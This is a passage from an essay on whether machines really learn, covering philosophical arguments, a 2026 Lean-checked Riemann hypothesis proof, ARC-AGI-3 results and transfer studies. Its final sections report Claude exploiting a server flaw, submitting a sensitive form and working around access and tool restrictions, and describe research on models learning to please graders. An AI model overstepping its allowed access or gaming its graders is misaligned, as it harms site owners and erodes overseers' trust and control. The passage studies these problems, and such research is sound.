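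Their appendix sets this out as a formal deduction, but it shows only that meeting the definition of machine learning does not guarantee that a machine meets the three conditions. A trained machine could still meet them, just as many schoolchildren can swim even though attending school does not guarantee it.

One objection the authors considered was that asking whether machines really learn is like asking whether aeroplanes really fly. They replied that aeroplanes obviously do fly, but no machine has what real learning requires, or will have it "in the remotely foreseeable future of our solar system".

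### Learning by reasoning alone

People also learn without a lesson, by thinking about what they have just noticed. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2020) calls this learning "from nothing" and illustrates it with two stories based on one author's experience. In one, Robert is at a grand dinner among strangers. A server fills one of his four glasses from a bottle labelled "Louis Roederer", a name he does not know. He sees bubbles, tastes that the wine is expensive, recalls which countries make such wine, and notices that the name sounds French, so he concludes that it is champagne. Since one of the three empty glasses is for water, he also concludes that at least two more wines are on offer.

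In the other story, Herman lies beside a campfire and wonders about a light crossing the sky. It makes no sound and moves too fast for a jet at high altitude. If such lights were alien spacecraft, the newspapers would be full of them. He concludes it is a satellite.

"From nothing" is an exaggeration, because both men use a good deal of earlier knowledge. The authors mean that neither has a teacher or a large set of examples. They count this as learning because it produces knowledge, which they define traditionally as justified true belief. They also require that the agent be able to state its justification so that others can inspect it. They argue that most of what AI researchers call learning fails this standard, though they allow that a neural network may acquire know-how, in Ryle's sense.

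The traditional definition has trouble with beliefs that are true by luck, like the time read from a stopped clock. In the philosopher Edmund Gettier's best-known example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most philosophers deny that Smith knows what he inferred. Bringsjord and colleagues say he does, but only at the lowest of six levels of strength, which run from "more likely than not" to "certain".

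This is hard to accept, because even much stronger evidence about the Ford would have given Smith no information about Brown. But grading beliefs is useful for judging machines, because an agent should hold a belief only as firmly as its grounds allow. An image classifier that is almost certain that a rabbit is a cat fails this test, whether or not anyone calls its output a belief.

### Kodelja's reply

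Kodelja accepts that the machine learning of 2019 did not meet the three conditions, but he argues that it could still be learning. "Real" can mean genuine, as with real pearls, or it can mean the highest form of something, as when a critic calls a novel real literature. A child who has memorized the nine times table has not reached the highest form of learning, but has not faked learning either. Samuel's checkers program also learned by rote. Kodelja argues that if the child's learning is real, so is the program's, and that more advanced programs have at least as good a claim. On this argument, a machine that does not meet the three conditions has still learned, but in a lower way.

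The reply is weakest in moving from the child to the program, since Hamlyn held that even rote learning in people involves some understanding. Otherwise it seems right to us, and it makes this part of the dispute a matter of words. But Bringsjord and his co-authors wanted developers to give the public a disclaimer about the word "learning", because most people who hear it think of schoolchildren and trainees. Whether the word misleads people depends on what the machines can do, and that has changed a great deal. Kodelja's comparison with animals and rote learners no longer fits a system that proves theorems.

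### What the proofs of 2026 show

The 2018 chapter takes an exercise from a first calculus course, proving that 4x − 5 approaches 7 as x approaches 3, and asks which machine that had learned this function could do it. Current chatbots can, by showing that 4x − 5 is within any chosen distance of 7 whenever x is within a quarter of that distance of 3. They can also define the sum of the first n odd numbers, calculate it and prove the rule in both of the pupil's ways. A sceptical examiner could reply that these proofs appear in many textbooks and that a system trained on them may be reciting, so proofs that no textbook contains are better evidence of understanding.

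On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below a given size and the number mathematicians predict.

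In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about simpler quantities. Take a whole number n and add up its divisors. Then add up the fractions 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n and call the total H. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

sum of the divisors of n ≤ H + eᴴ × ln H

For n = 6, the divisors add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. H is 2.45 and the right-hand side is about 12.83, so the statement holds narrowly. Any laptop can check one n after another this way, but such checks can't prove the statement for every n.

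In this form, the hypothesis resembles the questions that Bringsjord and his co-authors set as tests of understanding, such as whether the factorial of every number greater than 1 is even. (The factorial of 4, for example, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.) Both questions concern an easily defined function, and answering either requires a proof that something holds for every input. The proof about factorials takes one line, but mathematicians needed 167 years to prove the hypothesis.

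Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, which the volunteers completed within a day:

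- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard library before the proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

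The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on, and that they rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Few proofs by human authors have been checked so strictly. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it and had told Vakil.

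Of the three conditions, the third, proof, is fully met. The second, producing the values, is easy for a function like Lagarias's, and a chatbot with unlimited time and paper can also square any number. The first, in the form of a test, requires correct answers with proofs that the agent discovered itself. Alpöge deserves part of the credit here, since he guided Claude for months. But according to Torres, most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, so expert guidance is not always necessary. Trained machines have now passed the test the authors chose, which the authors did not expect to see happen in this solar system.

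Even in mathematics, where a machine can check the grounds, the reasons a system offers may differ from the ones that passed the check. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They showed that the result's written proof did not correspond to the machine-checkable Lean proof that came with it. The Lean proof may be valid, but it does not support the written argument.

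Outside mathematics it is harder to tell which reasons an answer rests on. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and explained their choices plausibly without ever mentioning the pattern. In the previous section's terms, they gave grounds, but these were not what connected the answer with the question. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this does not prove that machines lack grounds in general, but it does mean that a good explanation from a machine is weaker evidence than a good proof.

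### Is finding a proof the same as learning something?

Given unlimited time, a very simple program can find a proof of anything that has one. It writes out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and runs each one through a proof checker. The 2018 definition allows unlimited time, so this program meets all three conditions for the sum of the first n odd numbers, yet nobody would say that it understands odd numbers. The conditions can be defended as only necessary ones, but then meeting them does not establish understanding, and it matters how a machine found its proof.

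Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long. Claude cannot have found it by blind search, because even with only two choices per line, the number of combinations would have nearly 23,000 digits. Whatever found the proof must have been very good at telling promising steps from useless ones. Wertheimer would have recognised this as part of what he meant by understanding, which was seeing the features of a problem that matter.

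However, the first version was more than 200 times as long as the short one, which suggests that its makers had not yet seen clearly what was essential. In ordinary mathematical prose, it ran to more than 250,000 pages. The explaining had only begun by late November, when Rubinstein was drafting a guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but it did not prove any of them outright.

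Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. The science journalist Konstantin Kakaes had predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. A mathematician in that position resembles Wertheimer's pupils, with excellent grounds for believing the hypothesis but very little understanding of why it is true.

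A mathematician who proves a theorem also remembers doing so. A language model's internal numbers usually stay fixed while people use it, so a new conversation starts with no trace of the last one unless someone supplies the files. If Claude worked this way, the model itself was the same after the proof as before. It would then have met the demanding criterion of grounds without meeting even the broad definition of learning, which requires a lasting change. The lasting change was in the files and in the people who worked on them. We could call the model, its notes and its files one system and say that this system learned. That choice is partly verbal, but it matters in practice because someone who relies on the model needs to know whether it will have the result next time.

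### Searle's Chinese room

Bringsjord has long defended the philosopher John Searle's argument that no computer program can understand anything. He and his co-authors left it out of their 2018 argument because they wanted a test that did not depend on it. Now that machines pass tests of that sort, anyone who still denies that machines understand needs an argument like Searle's.

Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters to the shapes he should copy and pass out in reply. His replies read like those of a native speaker. Searle argued that he would still not understand a word, and that a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacked, because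 a program deals only in the shapes of symbols, and shapes alone do not give symbols a meaning.

Lean's proof checkers are a clear example of what he had in mind. They check over a million items by comparing strings of symbols according to fixed rules, and nobody supposes they understand prime numbers. It is less clear that the system that found the proof lacks such understanding.

Most of Searle's opponents are functionalists. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, such as being caused by certain inputs, interacting with other states and leading to certain actions. If so, it doesn't matter whether brain cells or silicon play that role. Bishop (2021) describes a premise they can add, that if computers can adequately model the brain, it should be possible to program them to act like minds. Searle could grant that too, because his Chinese room already acts as if it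 understood Chinese.

Functionalists reply that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though Searle, who is only one part of it, does not. No single brain cell of a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. The rule book cannot simply list a reply to each question, because 3,000 common characters can form about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ strings of 20 characters. Its rules have to break sentences into parts and keep track of who did what to whom.

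Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Functionalists think that he would then contain two systems. If you asked him in English what was funny about a Chinese joke, he would have no idea, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get a good explanation. They see no reason why the English answer should settle whether the system answering in Chinese understands.

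Each side relies on an intuition, and intuitions about unfamiliar mechanisms are unreliable. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone in 1864 objecting to James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The objector points out that a man waving a magnet in a dark room should produce such waves, yet the room stays dark. The objection fails because the waves are far too slow and weak for anyone to see. Likewise, a man shuffling paper might be too slow for us to recognise what the whole process amounts to.

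In the opening chapter of the volume that contains the 2018 argument, the philosopher Chuanfei Chin makes a similar point about a related thought experiment by Ned Block. Block imagined a billion people in China who reproduce the organisation of a human mind by passing signals to one another. It seems absurd that the whole nation would then have experiences. Chin notes that Block admits the brain does not intuitively seem like the right kind of thing to have experiences either. Chin concludes that such intuitions should not settle in advance what psychology and neuroscience may discover. Block's case concerns consciousness, but Chin suggests the same response would work for Searle's.

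Evidence can settle part of this dispute. Researchers can look for states inside a system that represent what its words are about, and test whether its answers depend on them. Some experiments on the structure that models learn from their data have tried to do this. If a system answered questions about a city correctly but contained nothing that represented the layout of the streets, that would count against its understanding the city. If it did contain such a map and used it to find detours, functionalists would say that it understood the layout, while Searle would say that the map was just more symbols. The two sides would then agree on what the system does and how it does it, and would disagree only over whether "understanding" also requires something like a conscious grasp of meaning, which nobody currently knows how to test for.

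### The book that "learned"

In Mind Matters' *Can machines really learn?*, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argues that computers don't learn, because only things with minds can. He compares them to a mathematics book that a teacher leaves on a table for the class. After many pupils have looked up multiplication or calculus, the binding cracks at those chapters, and the book tends to fall open there. It has become more useful without anyone intending it. The teacher can also crack the binding on purpose where he wants pupils to read, or ask a bookbinder to use less glue so that it cracks more easily. Egnor says the book has "learned" only in the way that new shoes learn the shape of our feet.

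The parable is a problem for Mitchell's definition of learning. If the task is to show readers the chapter they need, and the measure is how often the book falls open at the right place, the book's performance improves with experience. Anyone who accepts the definition for checkers programs must either accept that the book learns too or explain why a book is not a program.

In Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, Egnor quotes the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit's explanation that a computer can compare things and act differently depending on the result. Some would also require it to be able to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Shallit said a book with a cracked binding "isn't even close". Egnor answered with the example of his childhood baseball glove, which gradually took on the shape of his hand and the ball. He thinks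 the same thing happens in a computer, and that complexity only makes it harder to see.

A functionalist can agree that the book's binding and the computer's memory are both just matter that changes with use, but distinguish them by what the change makes possible. The binding records where people have opened the book, so it cannot help with a chapter that nobody has opened. If next year's class struggles with fractions, the book will still fall open at calculus for months. Samuel's second method gave his program better moves in positions it had never encountered, and Claude found a proof that nobody had written before. How much a change helps beyond the cases that produced it is an empirical question, and the change in the binding hardly helps at all.

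If, as Egnor argues, a device cannot learn because its parts merely change with use, it is also hard to see how a brain could. Some of the connections between brain cells grow stronger with use, and a single connection knows no more than a strip of glue. Egnor does not think that the brain is a computer made of flesh, so he can accept that a brain alone cannot learn and say that people learn because they have minds. But then his argument depends entirely on the premise that machines have no minds, and the example of the book gives us no reason to believe that, because everyone already agreed that books have none.

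### Rules and a shared life

Followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raise a different objection, which does not depend on what goes on inside a machine. In one of his examples, a teacher teaches a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil does well until 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. His claim is consistent with the earlier numbers, and no mental picture or formula would rule it out, because he could apply that in an odd way too. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, 1,004 is a mistake because the pupil is taking part in a practice in which people teach one another to add, correct each other, and agree on what counts as doing the same again.

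The network from the beginning of this section gave 119 for the sum of the first eleven odd numbers. Its internal numbers determined that answer, and the line it produced is as regular as the squares. We call the answer wrong because we fitted the network to add odd numbers. On this view, the network no more follows or breaks a rule than a river does when it flows.

The functionalist can accept that the standard comes from a practice, because the pupil's standard also comes from outside him. The pupil is a rule-follower because he responds to correction, checks his own work and objects when others make mistakes. A network that only outputs numbers does none of this, but some current systems do at least part of it. A system that works with Lean can try another proof step when Lean rejects one, and AI models helped readers find the problems in Masullo's draft. We can observe how reliably systems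 do such things. Someone who agrees that a system does all of them but still denies that it follows rules is disagreeing about what "follow" means.

The objection is stronger when applied to speaking. Rush Rhees, a friend and former student of Wittgenstein, discussed builders whose whole language consists of orders such as "slab" and "beam". He doubted that they would really be speaking if they used these words only on the job. Someone who speaks has things to say, and what they say in one place bears on what they do and say elsewhere. Some philosophers conclude that a talking robot is not a speaker, however well it connects words with objects, because speakers express themselves, which takes a life of their own.

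Zhifei He, in *Philosophical Foundations of Learning*, notes that an apology gets its meaning from its place in mending a relationship after an offence. A chatbot that gave wrong directions may apologise politely and then make the same mistake in its next conversation. We would stop calling it an apology if a person did that every day.

A functionalist will ask which parts of a life matter. In this example the machine lacks a memory of the offence and a tendency to behave differently afterwards. Engineers can build both, and we can test whether they have succeeded. Other parts, such as having something to lose, may be harder to build, but it still makes sense to look for them. If the reply is that only a living creature can have a life, no experiment can settle the question, because the answer follows from what "life" means. We find the objection persuasive for most present chatbots, but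 much less so as a claim about every possible machine.

Not all of Wittgenstein's followers draw the sceptical conclusion. Vázquez Hernández (2020), in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, that things we call by one name may overlap in various ways without all sharing a single feature. He compares two human learners: a pupil corrected by a teacher, and the composer Arnold Schönberg, who began writing violin music at nine without supervision. He then builds two small machine-learning programs, one that fits a line to examples with known answers and one that sorts unlabelled data into groups, and compares them with the human cases. He finds them similar enough to say that "learning" expresses one family-resemblance concept in people and machines.

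He also rejects the assumption, which Egnor shares with some AI enthusiasts, that a machine must have a mind if it really learns. In his view, we can properly say that a program has learned a pattern without implying that it has a mind. If he is right, engineers can keep using the word "learn", but we can infer very little from it about what a program will do when the pattern changes.

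## Do skills and aims learned in training carry over to new situations?

Researchers can measure what a program does in situations that differ from its training without first settling whether it understands anything, which makes transfer the best documented of the four criteria. But the results need careful interpretation. If a model was trained on most of the internet, its training data may have included something very like the "new" task. And a system that stays skilful in a new situation may use its skill for something nobody wanted.

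### Chollet's measure of intelligence

A chess program can beat every living player and be unable to play checkers. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that his field had been measuring skill when it should have been measuring how a system comes by it. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, developers can produce great skill in a system that hardly generalises at all. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Slightly simplified, his formula is

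intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω is the value that the person measuring it places on reaching that level.
- p is the probability of one particular course of experience (Chollet calls it a curriculum) that leads to this level. The sum Σ runs over all such courses.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training situations do not give away.
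- P, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start.
- E is the relevant information that the system takes in while learning, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with a P of 0.2. If one needs experience worth 0.2 and the other needs 0.6, their scores are 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 and 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A child who recites the nine times table perfectly scores 0, because the test covers only what the lesson taught, which makes GD 0.

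One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The formula also can't be calculated exactly, because Chollet measures GD, P and E by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the job, and no general procedure can find those. He has therefore built tests that approximate the formula.

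### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest of these tests, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones.

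To test how people do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games, with ten people on each. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, though a typical person would not solve them all.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful player makes by the number the machine makes, then squaring the result. Squaring lowers the score of a machine that finds the solution by trying everything. Later levels carry more weight. For example, if a typical successful player finishes each of a game's five levels in 10 moves, a machine that needs 10, 20 and 40 moves for the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 on those levels. With the five levels weighted from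 1 to 5, its total score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.19)/15, or about 11%.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Its successor Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, scores were much higher. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

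| Month (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with both settings on, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model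 had got past the first.

The headline of Constantin (2026) is *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This objection matters for comparing companies, but it does much less to undermine the evidence of transfer, because these memory features contain no advice about the games, and the human players could also remember what they had been thinking a move ago. The objection is stronger when a harness does contain advice, because part of the skill then belongs to the people who wrote it. With one such harness, which researchers had developed on three of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

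With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among players who finished the level, so it excludes those who failed. Astra's 99.9% run cost far more than human play, at nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted.

The scoring also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. It counts the moves made inside a game, which are part of E, but not the knowledge and training the player already had, which are enormous for a large model. The foundation suspects that some models trained heavily on its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. If a company had trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model's score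 would overstate how well it adapts to something new. Astra's result shows that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game of this general kind in very few moves, but not how much preparation that took.

Low scores need the same caution. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games in March, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were approximate and the public games are easier, but some of the early failure probably came from difficulty with pictures and space rather than with discovering rules.

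Much smaller systems now do well too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that runs on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of moves, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. This process is close to Dewey's description of reflection, and the agent does it without training on the test games.

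ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A street closure, for example, has no easy first level to introduce it.

### Taxi routes with detours

A model can predict its data very well without having found the rules that produced them. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi rides. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and wrote out a route for each as a list of directions, such as north, east or south-west, with "end" at the destination. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the next direction without giving them a map. One training set contained shortest routes, another the routes that would be shortest if street lengths varied slightly, which is roughly the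 effect of traffic, and a third random routes through the city.

The models had learned Manhattan by the usual measures. Practically all the turns they predicted were legal, and the researchers could usually work out a taxi's current intersection from a model's internal numbers. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways, but the model trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only about 10% of the time, and the model trained on random routes did so about half the time. The street map that the researchers drew from a model's routes included streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

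The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model had to find its way from there. The table shows the share of trips that still ended properly at the destination.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on routes with varied street lengths | Trained on random wanderings |
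|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

If each turn has a 1% chance of being forced, about a third of 40-turn trips include at least one forced turn. If the test trips were about that long, a single forced turn was usually enough to ruin a trip for the model trained on shortest routes. The models trained on wandering routes did far better, although they completed only 51% of trips when forced turns were most frequent and the researchers always forced the turn that the model considered least likely.

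The model trained on random routes also had the most training data, but that cannot fully explain its advantage. The set with varied street lengths was over ten times as large as the set of shortest routes, yet the model trained on it was no more robust. A more likely reason is that random routes include examples of being off course, which efficient routes lack. Hatano and Inagaki similarly thought that people develop adaptive expertise when their work varies.

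*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) makes a fair criticism of the original tests. Some of the test trips could require planning further ahead than anything in training, so a model with a good map might still fail because it planned badly. The researchers therefore changed the trips. They also used networks with 48 layers instead of 12, because tracking a position takes many steps of calculation, and found that the extra depth helped substantially.

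*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the cause more closely. On 10,000 rides, the researchers forced the least likely suitable turn with a probability of 75%. Their model stopped at the goal on 63.6% of the rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. The model encoded the taxi's position internally. One forced turn did not disturb this encoding much, but repeated ones produced long, improbable rides far from the goal, during which the encoding grew weaker. When the researchers corrected the encoded position, rides that would have failed recovered. This model therefore had something like a map, but it lost track of the taxi's position under conditions unlike its training.

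None of these models was used to drive a car, and all are much smaller than current chatbots. They matter because the standard test of next-step accuracy did not reveal their weaknesses. Anyone who looked only at the 0% row would have thought the three models equally good.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could say where a planet would be next year, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why they do. Two bodies attract each other with a force

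F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If you double the distance, the force falls to a quarter. The law covers falling apples and tides as well as planets, so it transfers in a way that Kepler's ellipses do not.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of these a transformer finds. They trained one on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extrapolated. They reasoned that a learner with only a few examples must rely on what it already assumes. Finally, they used a program to search for a simple formula that fit the model's answers.

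The formulas were nonsense. They differed from one sample of solar systems to another, and one was a cosine of a cosine of a mass, with no distance in it. A test with the board game Othello suggested what the models had learned instead. They tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, which is all a model needs to predict the next move. The researchers also found that models with better assumptions did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the real rules.

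More data did not solve the problem, but changes to the training did. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer found the ellipses once it treated positions as continuous quantities and practised on slightly noisy histories. To find forces, it also had to work from only the last few positions. There is a simple reason why this should help. If a planet moves in small time steps,

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

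so a model that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the force. A model that sees the whole orbit can just continue the curve. The failure was thus not a fixed limit of transformers. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and someone who trains a model on the weather or the stock market does not have that help in choosing the restrictions.

### The coin at the end of the level

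The taxi models lost their skill when conditions changed, but a system can also keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points.

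In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, unlike in Samuel's imagined program, where the reversed sign would have led the program to learn a badly specified goal. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it learned only from points, and running to the right earned exactly the same points on every training level. Nothing in training therefore favoured one goal over the other. Wertheimer's pupils were in a similar position, since every drawing in their lesson lay on its long side.

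Variety in training helped here too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, the agents missed it less often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to train an agent that went for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that also led to the right goal, without varying the coin's position in training. Its agent kept learning on the changed levels, where it received no reward.

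Designers can easily vary a coin's position once they notice that it never moves. In a larger system, they would have to think of every feature that happened to accompany success in training.

### Pleasing the grader

When a large language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a grader scores its outputs. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. Developers hope the model learns to do what its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can see which of the two the model has learned.

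*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the coin and describes a way to tell the two aims apart. If a model were convinced only that its grader likes one way of writing a loop in a program, and then wrote its loops that way, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users like that style too. So the researchers convinced the model that the grader wants one style and that the users or developers want the other.

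*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes instilling beliefs about graders in a model by training it on invented documents that treat those beliefs as fact. The later test question then doesn't have to mention graders, which makes it harder for the model to recognise the question as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that such training can push a model towards pleasing its grader, but we cannot infer from it how strongly released models do so. The run included no safety training, and the disagreements concerned small matters of style, on which a model may have little reason to take the developers' side.

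*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show how diverse training can strengthen an AI's tendency to work out what the grader wants. At first, the AI solves a certain task by a specialised habit a hundred times as often as by working out what the grader wants. Each success makes the approach that produced it 1% stronger. If there is only this one task, the ratio is still a hundred to one after 1,000 successes for each approach. If training is spread over ten tasks, each with its own habit, each habit gets only 100 successes and grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Working out what the grader wants succeeds on every task, so it gets all 1,000 successes and grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. It ends up nearly 80 times as strong as any of the habits.

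These numbers are only an illustration. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out even rarer and still dominate after training, as long as the training is diverse enough. So far, it is only a hypothesis that more diverse training has this effect on real language models.

This is consistent with CoinRun, where variety fixed the problem. In both cases, variety removes behavior that works only in some situations. In CoinRun that left the agent going for the coin, as the designers wanted, but it may leave a language model pleasing its grader. If the grader overlooks the same kind of fault in every task, more tasks will not teach the model to avoid it.

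### Carrying on past an obstacle

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that the company's model Claude took on real websites during testing or internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

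In most of these cases, Claude used its skill at finding another way in when it should have stopped. A new office worker who found a filing cabinet locked would usually ask somebody first. Goal misgeneralisation is one possible explanation. If nearly every task in training has a solution, "finish the task" and "finish the task within its limits" will usually earn the same reward, and the model has few chances to learn that stopping can be right. Claude may instead have failed to recognise the restriction, or assumed that the task gave it permission. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell from the actions alone which is correct.

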